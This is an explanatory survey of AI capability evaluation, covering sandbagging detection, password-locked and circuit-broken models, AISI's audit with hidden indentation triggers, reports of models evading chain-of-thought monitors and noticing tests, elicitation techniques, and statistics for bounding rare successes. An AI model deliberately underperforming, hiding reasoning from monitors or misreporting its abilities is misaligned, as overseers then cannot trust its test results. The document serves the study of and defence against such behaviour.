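In *GDPevo*, a language model writes the graders in advance as ordinary programs. They always give the same output the same mark, but a mistake in one would affect every run. Zhou and colleagues checked the programs by changing one business result at a time and confirming that only the matching item changed. They also had GPT-5.5 and a human operator attempt the new tasks together, with access to the practice answers and their marking schemes. These pairs scored 91.6%, so faulty grading cannot explain most of the marks that models lost in the main experiment.

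Some measurements have no answer key that a program could check against. For example, Anthropic's R&D automation index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude leads, depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anand and colleagues cite research in which language models acting as judges favoured their own output. The index could still show a trend if the same model applied the same standard throughout, but its level isn't a reliable lower bound until people have checked the ratings that credit Claude with leading the work.

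### Summarising the results

Correct grades can still lead to a wrong conclusion. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* that an agent without guidance will try a few tasks and mistake luck for a real effect. Their agent, a model with 27 billion parameters, does household chores in a text-based simulation. Between stretches of work, it studies its record, rewrites some of its parameters and decides whether the change helped.

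To make that decision more reliable, the changed and unchanged versions attempt the same tasks with the same random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run. Let d be the changed version's result on a task minus the unchanged version's. The agent receives the average difference and its standard error, and the software labels the difference as noise unless

|average of d| > 2 × s / √n

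where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of tasks. Pairing helps because a hard task lowers both results and so largely cancels out. Fan and colleagues also have the agent run only the first few steps of many tasks, which costs as much as a few complete ones. For tuning, the agent uses the share of steps it wastes by running out of text before choosing an action, because this measure is much more precise than the share of tasks completed.

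An agent that tests many changes will sometimes pass this threshold by luck. If none of the changes had any effect, about 5% of tests would exceed two standard errors. The agent ran 13 paired tests in its one successful session, and 13 independent tests of useless changes would produce at least one apparent effect about half the time. The agent therefore gets a single confirmation test on 256 practice tasks that it could not use earlier.

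Only one of the four sessions produced a change that the agent kept. In the confirmation test, that change reduced wasted steps by 6.3 percentage points. On a separate set of tasks the agent had never seen, it reduced them by 6.4 points, and the completion rate rose from 41.6% to 45.2%. In the fourth session, the agent appeared to complete more tasks in its own tests but not in the confirmation test, and the agent withdrew the change.

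Fan and colleagues designed the paired tests, the threshold and the reserved tasks, although they call the agent its own examiner. Without the reserved tasks, the agent might have kept its fourth-session change and reported an improvement. A smaller, 9-billion-parameter model submitted a change under the same rules without requesting a paired test, and the change failed the confirmation. These safeguards can also hide real improvements, because an improvement too small for the test to detect gets the same label as no improvement.

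## Could the model be holding back, and does training bring the ability out?

Paired tests and reserved tasks protect a result against luck, but not against a model that fails on purpose. The agent in the password case might know how to recover the password but still run a few pointless commands and report "not capable".

### Sandbagging, refusal, imitation and failure

In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) distinguish sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) from refusal and ordinary failure. When a model refuses, it openly declines the task, whereas a sandbagging model appears to attempt it.

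A model may also do poor work because it is imitating poor work. Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, and much of that text is mediocre. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which some models gave worse answers to users who said they were uneducated. Such a model isn't trying to mislead anyone, and a different prompt may be enough to get the better answer. An agent that stops early because it wrongly thinks it has finished isn't sandbagging either. In a plain failure, the model makes a real attempt and can't do the task in that configuration.

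Sandbagging is hard to count because, as *Propensities Please* (2026) points out, it means performing below an ability that may be unknown. That paper counts an answer as sandbagged only if it is wrong and a second language model reads the whole transcript and judges the error deliberate. This rule excludes honest mistakes but misses sandbagging that leaves no trace in the reasoning. Stated intentions can also mislead. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes models that wrote that they intended to underperform on programming tasks and then produced correct code.

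On a multiple-choice test, a score well below chance suggests that the test-taker knows the right answers and is avoiding them, since someone who didn't know them would usually score near chance. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows this check from neuropsychology, where clinicians use it to detect feigned impairment. The check doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives 25 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 4.3, so a score of 10 would be more than three standard deviations below the average.

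A model can underperform without triggering this check. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes a pilot study of small models told to underperform. None of the 12 conditions produced scores significantly below chance. One of the models, Llama-3-8B, complied by favouring certain positions in the list, choosing option E or F 58% of the time. In the experiments by Niyigaba and colleagues, the much larger Llama-3.3-70B scored only 6.5% on a set of science questions when the prompt gave it a reason to answer wrongly, compared with about 25% expected from guessing. A score that far below chance is strong evidence of hidden knowledge, provided the model gave valid answers, but a score at chance doesn't rule out sandbagging.

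Self-run evaluations are especially vulnerable to sandbagging because the model that might be hiding an ability also controls how much effort goes into the test and what gets reported. When an outside evaluator chooses the tasks and insists on further attempts, a sandbagging model can affect the result only through its performance. A model running its own test can also ignore promising approaches, stop early and write a misleading summary. A model that can solve 80% of a set of tasks but deliberately fails half of those will score 40%, the same as an honest model that can solve only 40%, and running more tasks of the same kind won't distinguish them. A copy of the model may not help as a grader, since it could have the same reason to hide the ability.

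A model holding back on a test could have serious consequences, because developers rely on low scores in their safety arguments. In one of its risk reports, Anthropic bases part of its case on a model's limited ability at long software tasks, and then considers whether sandbagging could make the model look less capable than it is.

### Do current models sandbag unprompted?

There is much better evidence that models can sandbag than that they often do so without being told to. Niyigaba and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which models deliberately underperformed without an explicit instruction. The experimenters built the scenarios to see whether this could happen, so the results don't show how common it is in ordinary tests. The more recent experiment in *Propensities Please* is further from spontaneous behaviour, because its prompt gave the model a goal, a warning that a high score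 on a dangerous-capability test would lead to the model's modification, and the conclusion that it should covertly underperform.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on evaluations undetected when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling this reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests where Astra was told to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. The results are weak evidence that Astra would deliberately underperform without such instructions, but they make the absence of suspicious reasoning less reassuring.

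According to a passage that thezvi quotes, Anthropic had a model check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6 for sandbagging or refusals. thezvi objects that this relies on the tested model announcing in its visible reasoning that it is holding back. As thezvi describes it, Anthropic thinks a model might not always say so but is unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it. That argument is reasonable for a model that sandbags often, but weaker for one that sandbags rarely, on a few important tasks. The findings about Astra suggest that the argument may become weaker still.

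A model has to recognise that it is being tested to sandbag only when it matters, and newer models mention being tested more often. The news outlet Transformer reports that Astra wrote about being evaluated much more often than Sol did, and that the true rate may be higher because Astra puts less of its reasoning into words. Apollo Research, which had early access to Astra, concluded that this limited what its own tests could show. thezvi reports a similar rise in Claude Opus 4.8 compared with Opus 4.7 and Mythos. Petri, an automated testing tool, gave the opposite result, but Anthropic seems confident that it is wrong.

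OpenAI uses the term *metagaming* for a model's reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. It uses *oversight gaming* only when the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. Sandbagging would be oversight gaming, but frequent metagaming alone doesn't show that a score is too low, because a model that recognises a test may try harder.

### Hiding an ability in order to find it

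When a model is suspected of sandbagging, its full ability is unknown, so nobody can tell how much of it a given technique has recovered. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore hid abilities in a model on purpose. They collected answers to the same kinds of problem from a strong model and a weak one, then trained the strong model on both sets. The training prompts contained a password (unrelated to the one in the password case) only when they were paired with the strong model's answers. The resulting *password-locked model* imitates the weak model unless the password is present.

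The researchers then tried to recover the ability without using the password. Since they could measure the model's score both with and without it, they knew how much there was to recover:

recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

A recovery of 1 means that the technique brought out as much ability as the password does.

Greenblatt and colleagues password-locked models with about 7 billion parameters on programming, maths, explaining bugs in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On tasks that required long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from one area of maths also unlocked the others, and fine-tuning could unlock abilities hidden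 behind different passwords.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from a weaker, error-prone model, the locked model became better than that model but usually stayed well below its own score with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions from some real evaluations, such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, which fine-tuned it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

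An evaluator who lacks good demonstrations but can recognise correct answers can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability at programming and explaining bugs. It worked less well in maths when the locked model was imitating a very weak one, because the locked model produced too few correct answers to reward.

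### Comparing techniques on the same locked models

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) evaluated several elicitation techniques on models with hidden abilities. Some models were password-locked, and others were *circuit-broken*, meaning that training disrupts the model's internal activity on chosen inputs. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes this earlier work as supporting the finding that fine-tuning on a few examples recovers locked abilities. *The Elicitation Game* also had some success with anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to comply with harmful requests.

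Niyigaba and colleagues later tried their own set of techniques on these models, which are all versions of Mistral. The "instruct" versions come from a model trained to follow instructions, and the "base" versions come from one that wasn't. The table gives accuracy after each technique. Guessing would score 25% on four-option questions.

| Technique | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
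|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Random noise added to the parameters | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added parameters | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Training adjustments to selected attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

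On the password-locked models, both prompting techniques beat ordinary fine-tuning, which seems to contradict the earlier research. The number of demonstrations may explain the difference. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred on a multiple-choice test, whereas Niyigaba and colleagues studied how much ability one can recover with very few, using only four or sixteen in some comparisons. The circuit-broken instruct model was harder to unlock. Both prompting techniques left it close to chance, and even the best training method reached only 39.2%.

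The last row of the table shows a new technique. Attention heads are components that determine which parts of a text the model draws on as it processes each word. Niyigaba and colleagues measured how closely the activity of different heads varied together, and found that groups of heads were less connected when a model was sandbagging. Switching off the heads that had lost the most connections restored some of the hidden ability. The new technique starts from this point and then trains small adjustments to the same heads. Niyigaba and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the lost connections cause sandbagging.

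The best technique also depended on the model. When Niyigaba and colleagues used only prompts to make models underperform, Llama-3.3-70B scored 16.5% on MMLU. Five solved examples raised its score to only 20.0%, but fine-tuning a small set of added parameters raised it to 74.5%. Qwen3-32B scored higher with the solved examples (73.0%) than with the same kind of fine-tuning (57.1%). An evaluator who tried only one technique could have missed most of the hidden ability in one of these models.

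### An audit that could not tell who was sandbagging

In the experiments described so far, the researchers knew which models had hidden abilities. But in AISI's audit of December 2025, a blue team had to work out which of five models prepared by a red team were sandbagging, and on which tasks. The two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, were both based on Llama-3.3-70B and imitated a model with 8 billion parameters. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on cybersecurity challenges. Oak's "password" was a change in the indentation of the text describing its tools. Two of the three honest models had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as using double negatives or switching between languages.

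In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using *probes* to check the models' internal activity for signs of deception. It classified only Oak correctly. It put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three honest models and called Cedar "the only model that should be deployed".

Cedar was so convincing because it made the same kind of mistake as the weak model it was imitating. For example, when asked to count the musical instruments in a list that included five trombones, Cedar counted the trombones as one item and answered 8, but with the password it gave the correct answer, 11. An AI agent that reviewed transcripts for the blue team accused one of the honest models, partly because its accuracy, 49.9%, was suspiciously close to 50%.

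Prompting misled the team because the honest models sometimes improved as much as the sandbagging models, even with irrelevant prompts such as Bible verses. The probes detected deception in Cedar, but they also reacted to double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to act on the result.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It took one transcript of Claude Opus 4 solving a task, fine-tuned the suspect model on it repeatedly and retested the model on similar tasks. This exposed Cedar and made the team less suspicious of one honest model. But the team had no time to train Oak on the cybersecurity challenges, and training it on other tasks did not improve its score on them. The team therefore became less suspicious of Oak and finished with only two of the five models classified correctly.

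Taylor and colleagues found afterwards that one demonstration of a cybersecurity challenge would have raised Oak's score on such challenges by about 35 percentage points. Training on a single example from the right task removed the underperformance in both sandbaggers. It was less reliable for detecting sandbagging, since it also raised one honest model's score on difficult science questions by 10 points. Anti-refusal training, which had worked in earlier studies, recovered none of the lost performance.

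Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect, and recommend that developers fine-tune models on the tasks being tested. This mostly helps capability evaluations, because the evaluator doesn't have to settle whether the earlier failures were deliberate. But an agent testing itself in a sandbox usually can't retrain itself, and an evaluator shouldn't rely on a suspected sandbagger to choose or write the training demonstrations.

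### Did training reveal the ability or teach it?

Oak's score rose by 35 points after training, but the password raised it by only 13. The recovery formula gives about 2.7, so training did far more than undo the lock. Cedar also performed better after training than with its password. The extra improvement may have come from the demonstration, or from ability that the password had not fully brought out. The blue team also kept the stage of training with the largest gain on the evaluation, which could have exaggerated the gains.

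A locked model can improve after training on one example because it already has a good and a bad way of answering and only has to learn which to use. A long demonstration contains many clues about which one is wanted. An MMLU answer is one of four options, so it carries at most two bits of information (log₂ 4), which helps explain why Greenblatt and colleagues needed so many more examples on that test.

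Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, have a way to measure how much a model learns from its training examples. They warn that an ability the model has but doesn't show and an ability it lacks can produce the same score before training. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), compares the model's error on each example before training on it with the error of the finished model on new examples:

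EDL = sum over training examples of (error before training on the example − final test error)

The error is measured in bits. For a yes-or-no question, a coin-flip guess has an error of one bit, and a confident correct answer has an error of zero. Imagine two models that start by guessing and, after 100 training examples, answer every new question correctly. The first needs only one example to reach this level, so its EDL is 1 bit. The second improves steadily over all 100 examples, and its EDL is about 50 bits. Training probably revealed an ability the first model already had and taught the second a new one, although the two models' scores before and after training are identical.

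However, a model can sometimes learn from even a single example. In the AISI audit, training on one winning game of tic-tac-toe brought most models close to a perfect score. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every time by repeating the demonstrated moves. To find out whether a model has learned something more general, an evaluator has to change the task, here by varying how the opponent plays.

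The type of training also doesn't show whether it revealed an ability or created one. Demonstrations from a stronger model, like those used in the audit, may contain skills that the trained model lacked, so fine-tuning on them could create abilities. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) notes the temptation to assume instead that fine-tuning on demonstrations reveals abilities and reinforcement learning creates them.

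How much this matters depends on who might use the model. For an actor who can afford the training, an improvement counts towards the model's capability whether training brought out a hidden ability or taught a new one. Donoway and colleagues point out that bringing out a hidden ability may need very little data and computation, while the barrier to teaching a new one is higher and more predictable. For an actor who can only write prompts, Greenblatt and colleagues suggest a narrower test, under which a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the ability itself, so it could ask the model to act as a professional translator but could not include a French–English dictionary. An improvement that appears only after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show what this actor could get from the model by prompting.

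### Are artificial locks too easy to undo?

Previous research had found that fine-tuning often changes a model only superficially, so a lock that researchers add to a finished model might be much easier to remove than a habit of withholding that develops during the model's main training. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with small models that learned to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. They locked some models after training and others from the start. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but fine-tuning eventually unlocked them too.

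This only partly answers the objection. The models had just 18 million parameters, and whether they performed well still depended on one simple signal. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that a real model might withhold an ability in much more complicated ways that depend on its situation. Their larger locked models had also received special training in the strong behaviour, which may have made that behaviour easier to bring back.

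Taylor and colleagues also warn that their locked models may be easier to elicit than a model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals. Such a model might adapt to the attempt and resist elicitation by reinforcement learning. But it could be easier to catch if it has to reason about when to underperform, because its written reasoning might reveal the plan. The locked models did not need to plan, since their training had already fixed when they would fail.

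Fine-tuning is also harder to apply to the tasks that matter most. Greenblatt and colleagues note that good demonstrations may not exist once a model's hidden ability exceeds the demonstrators' own. For open-ended work such as research, Taylor and colleagues doubt that anyone could write an ideal example, and demonstrations from another model could disrupt how a reasoning model works. Where good demonstrations exist, even one is worth trying. If the score doesn't improve, the evaluator still has to consider whether the demonstrations were poor or, as when the blue team trained Oak, came from the wrong task.

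## How many failed attempts does it take to say anything?

Even an honest model in a sound test can fail by bad luck. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent that recovers a password in one run may miss it in the next. If it succeeds in 10% of runs, the chance that ten runs all fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%. An evaluator who concluded from those ten failures that the agent couldn't do the task would be wrong.

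### The limit after zero successes

Suppose an agent's true success rate is p and its attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. The probability that n attempts all fail is then (1 − p)^n. By convention, evaluators rule out any rate at which an unbroken run of failures would have a probability below 5%. The highest rate left is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05:

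upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and is close enough for most purposes once n exceeds about 30.

| Failures in a row | Highest success rate not excluded | Chance of a success in ten more tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.5% |

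These limits have 95% confidence, meaning that an evaluator who always follows this rule will set a limit below the true rate at most 5% of the time. The probability that this particular model's rate is below the limit also depends on how plausible the ability was before the test.

Ruling out a success rate of 1% takes 299 straight failures, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. AISI paid about $10 for an average run in its study of large token budgets, so 299 runs at that price would cost about $3,000 for a single task.

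*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to eight sets of test prompts that developers cite as evidence of safety. Seven of the eight contain at least 299 prompts, but the largest has only 2,100. On AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts, a model that gives a harmful answer 0.1% of the time would still give none in 59% of tests. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, still sees value in such tests. Finding no harmful answers in 520 prompts puts the rate below 0.57%, which is useful to know if the harm in question would be common.

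Excluding very rare events takes a very large number of samples. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses a rule that can exclude new kinds of bad behaviour above a certain frequency, allowing for up to ten kinds at once. With about 700,000 samples, the lowest frequency it can exclude is 0.00286%, or roughly 1 in 35,000, and only if the search for such behaviour misses nothing.

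The 5% convention does not account for how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers an evaluator deciding whether a model's harm rate is 1% or an acceptable 0.5%, with the two equally likely beforehand. If releasing the unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the evaluator needs 915 attempts without harm before release is the better choice. For rates of 0.01% and 0.005%, the number rises to about 92,000.

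### Rare successes and repeated tries

A low success rate offers little protection against somebody who can keep trying. With rate p and k independent tries, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

After 30 failures, a success rate of 9.5% per try is still possible, and at that rate ten tries would produce at least one success about 63% of the time. To show that ten tries would produce a success less than 5% of the time, an evaluator would need 585 straight failures. The chance of success over repeated tries matters most when a person can easily try again after a failure and can recognise a success.

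On a long task, the risk also depends on how much progress the model keeps after a failure. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a 2024 test in which two Gemini 1.0 models tried to implement a research paper. The task had four stages. The testers started each model ten times from a prepared position at the beginning of each stage, and both models failed every time. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts such a model could make in use before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If every failure sends the model back to the beginning, it can make at least 169 attempts, or 185 according to a computer-assisted proof. If it keeps the stages it has completed, the limit is only 10.

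The same forty failures therefore support very different claims about safety. Both calculations also assume that the model's chance of passing a stage is never higher than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. An agent that learns from its failures or finds a way around a stage would break this assumption, and the test cannot rule out either.

### Statistical power and when to stop

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat a claim of absence as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator sets a threshold for the success rate in advance, runs n attempts and checks whether successes are few enough to conclude that the true rate is below the threshold. The simplest test allows no successes, but a longer one can allow a few. With a threshold of 1%, the evaluator can allow one success in 473 attempts or two in 628.

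The *power* of such a test is the chance that a model whose rate is below the threshold will pass. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would get through 299 attempts without a success only 74% of the time, but would pass the 628-attempt test 97% of the time. A test of 30 attempts has no power at a 1% threshold, because even 30 failures can't rule out rates of up to 9.5%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings are underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

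Comparing two models takes even more data. Kaur calculates that an evaluator would need about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in harm rate from 1% to 0.5%.

An evaluator can save attempts by checking the results along the way, but only with a stopping rule fixed in advance. Someone who started the count again after every success would eventually see 299 failures in a row from a model with a 1% success rate. The sequential probability ratio test, which *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) describes, avoids this problem. The evaluator chooses a negligible rate L and a worrying rate H, and keeps a running total that starts at zero:

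- After a success, add ln(H / L).
- After a failure, add ln((1 − H) / (1 − L)), which is a small negative number.
- Stop and conclude that the rate is worrying if the total rises above ln((1 − β) / α).
- Stop and conclude that the rate is negligible if the total falls below ln(β / (1 − α)).

Here α and β are the accepted chances of a false alarm and of missing a worrying rate, respectively. With L at 0.1%, H at 1% and both error chances at 5%, the test ends after 326 straight failures. A single success cancels out about 254 failures. If the true rate is 0.1%, the test takes about 400 attempts on average, whereas a fixed-length test with the same error limits needs 628. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi put the average saving from their own sequential procedure at up to 40% when the capability is absent.

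Testing several capabilities adds chances for a mistake. If ten abilities all lie right at the threshold, separate tests at 95% confidence will wrongly clear at least one up to 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, one of two that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive for this problem, divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of capabilities. For ten capabilities and a 1% threshold, it raises the number of consecutive failures required for each capability from 299 to 528. A developer who will release the model only if it passes all ten tests doesn't need this correction, because a model with even one dangerous ability has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that ability.

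### Attempts that are not independent

When an agent tries one command after another in a single session, its attempts are not independent, because each command depends on what the last one returned. Kaur argues that an expert who issues a hundred probes, adapting each to the previous answer, has run only one trial. By that standard, the agent in the password case failed once in its twenty minutes, and one failure rules out only success rates above 95%.

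Repeated runs on the same few tasks cause a similar problem. If an agent makes ten fresh attempts at each of 30 tasks and fails all 300, the limit for any one task is based on ten failures and is 25.9%. The limit for tasks of this kind in general depends on how similar the attempts at each task are. If all the attempts are independent, the evaluator has 300 failures and a limit of 1.0%. If the agent either always or never solves a given task, repeating the task adds no information, so the evaluator effectively has 30 failures and a limit of 9.5%.

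Most cases lie somewhere between these extremes. A standard correction estimates the effective number of attempts as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same task. With ten attempts per task and a correlation of only 0.1, 300 attempts are worth about 158. Kaur warns that putting this number into the zero-success formula gives only a rough answer. There is also a practical difficulty, which is that a record of nothing but failures has no variation from which to estimate ρ. Unless the evaluator has a good estimate from elsewhere, it is safer to count tasks than attempts.

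Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how related questions affect the standard error of ordinary benchmark scores, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, and accounting for this grouping made the standard error about three times as large. Miller also shows why adding new questions helps more than repeating old ones. If a model's chances of answering the questions correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, having it answer each question four times halves the variance of its score (the square of the standard error), but no number of repeats can cut the variance by more than two-thirds. Adding questions can keep reducing it toward zero.

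### An observed rate is only an estimate

Chance can also make a model look better than it is. A model's true success rate on a test is a lower bound on its capability, but the observed rate may be higher than the true one. An agent with a true rate of 8.7% would succeed in at least 3 of 10 runs 5% of the time. An evaluator who sees 3 successes in 10 runs can therefore claim, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is at least 8.7%. With 30 successes in 100 runs, that minimum is about 22%. With one success in 10 runs, it is only 0.5%.

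Small tests need exact limits like these. Miller gives the usual formula for the standard error of a success rate s over n attempts as √(s(1 − s)/n). This is convenient for large tests, but with no successes it gives zero, as if ten failures had proved that the agent could never succeed.

### Picking the best score

Capability is the highest true success rate across the available configurations. An evaluator who tries many configurations and reports the best score can overstate it, because the best score is often due partly to luck. Suppose 20 configurations each have a true success rate of 20%, and the evaluator tests each on 25 tasks. The best of the 20 scores will average about 36%, so reporting it as a lower bound would overstate the model's capability by about 16 percentage points.

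The simplest remedy is to rerun the winning configuration on fresh tasks and report only the new result. That result is a valid floor on the actor's capability even if the evaluator picked the wrong winner, because the actor can do at least as well as any configuration it could use. Fan and colleagues' agent had to pass a similar check before it could keep a self-modification.

An evaluator can also set aside data to confirm several candidates at once. In a worked example, *StepCOPS* (2026) uses one part of the data to propose a minimum score for each of 24 candidates and a separate part to test those minimums. The Bonferroni correction confirms nine of them. Holm's method, which relaxes the standard slightly each time a candidate passes, offers the same overall protection against error and confirms a tenth. The tenth has the highest confirmed minimum, so the choice of correction changes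 which candidate ranks first.

### More attempts do not close the elicitation gap

All these limits apply to the success rate in the conditions tested. Kaur points out that an observed rate depends on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat being modelled and how the evaluator samples attempts, as well as on the model.

The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) show in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that random sampling can give a guarantee about average performance without any assumptions about how the model works, but only for the distribution of tasks sampled. They also prove that a limited number of tests cannot in general establish a claim about every case, such as that a model always adds correctly, because the model could make all its errors on untested cases. Similarly, a model that fails every test could still succeed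 on untested cases.

Spreading attempts over many configurations helps find one that works, but it weakens the limit on each configuration's success rate. If an evaluator tries 20 configurations 15 times each and all 300 attempts fail, the 1% limit applies only to the average success rate of those 20. The best of them could still succeed 18% of the time, and the limit doesn't cover configurations the evaluator didn't try.

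In the invented example with three configurations, if A, the single prompt without tools, failed 3,000 times in a row, the upper limit on its success rate would fall to 0.1%, but the untried configuration C would still succeed 40% of the time.

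## When can failed tests support the claim that an ability is absent?

No number of failures in one configuration can rule out success in another, so a claim that an ability is absent needs an argument about untested configurations. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, examines what such an argument has to assume. It defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on the model's score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment.

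The evaluator first chooses a measure of the risk, then builds a substitute task that resembles the dangerous one or consists of its easier parts. The evaluator then tries to elicit the agent's best performance on the substitute and extrapolates from that result to the risk. In the password case, the measure might be how many programs a month a thief could break into with the agent's help, and the substitute might be a set of sample programs.

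Failures on the substitute limit the real risk only if four things are true:

- The test tasks are no harder than the dangerous task.
- The elicitation is at least as good as anything the relevant actor could manage.
- The model isn't withholding ability that it would use outside the test.
- The conditions of use stay the same.

### Tasks no harder than the danger

A model that can't do a necessary part of a dangerous job can't do the whole job alone. In 2024, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 77 tasks designed to be easier than autonomous cybercrime or automated AI research. Consistent failure on these easier tasks would be some evidence that the model wasn't dangerous, though a good score wouldn't show that it was.

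The tasks have to be easier for the model, not just for people. A task that people find easy can be hard for a model because it depends on information that human testers used without noticing, or on a website that blocks bots. The tasks also have to test something the danger requires. METR (2024) concedes in an example protocol for testing autonomous abilities that a model could be very dangerous without doing well on its tasks, for instance if it were extraordinarily persuasive but poor at using computers. Barnett and Thiergart point out that safety arguments often depend on the assumption that evaluators will see precursor abilities before dangerous ones. A model with uneven abilities like these could break that assumption.

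When an agent chooses its own tasks, nobody has checked any of this. The sample program in the password case might be much better protected than the programs a thief would target.

### More elicitation than the actor could manage

Redwood Research uses the term *human-bounding elicitation* for work that sets an upper bound on what people could get a model to do. A red team stands in for the people who might misuse the model, and the bound holds if the team is at least as capable as they are. Redwood's example is 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists, who are probably fewer and less skilled. No developer could hire a team to stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, so this argument can't cover everything people might do with an openly released model.

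METR suggests that if a developer's own team can't elicit much greater ability in a month, that is "moderately good evidence" that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. The team may still have missed a simple trick, and general progress on agents may later make the improvement easy.

An agent working for twenty minutes in a fixed sandbox can't stand in for such a team.

### Failures that don't count as inability

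No team can try every elicitation method, so METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines suggest doing some basic elicitation and then looking at why the agent still fails. Evaluators treat the remaining failures differently depending on how easily someone could fix them.

| Kind of failure | Example | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: a small fix would work on almost any task | The agent refuses, gives up with budget left or hits a software bug | Fixes the problem and reruns the task, patches the run, or counts it as a success |
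| Real: there is no obvious fix | The agent reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Tries to improve the agent on practice tasks, then leaves any failures in the final test |
| Tradeoff: a fix exists but could do harm on other tasks | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Treats it as spurious, or works on it in practice and leaves what remains |

Fixable failures shouldn't count as inability, because anyone who wanted the result would fix them. Counting them as successes may overstate the model's ability, but overstating it is the safer mistake when estimating an upper bound. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20 of 100 runs, and 40 of its 80 failures are fixable. Its measured success rate is 20%, but an evaluator seeking an upper bound would count those 40 failures as successes and start from 60%.

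METR applied this method to 152 of GPT-4o's failed runs and classed 78 of the failures as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as tradeoffs. It then took ten failed runs in which the agent had jumped to an unsupported conclusion. METR returned each run to that point, sampled new actions until one avoided the mistake, and let the agent continue. Four of the ten succeeded. Three of the other six failed because the agent began repeating itself, so fixing one spurious failure can expose another.

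If 40% of the spurious failures in the invented example became successes, the success rate would be 36%. That conversion rate is doubtful, because METR had picked a mistake it expected to be easy to fix. Even the 60% isn't a proven limit, since someone may find a fix for one of the "real" failures. METR acknowledges in *Resources* that the method can also miss a fixable weakness that never shows up as a specific failure, such as generally poor reasoning that a new technique would improve. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation with the guidelines when it published them, and it called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

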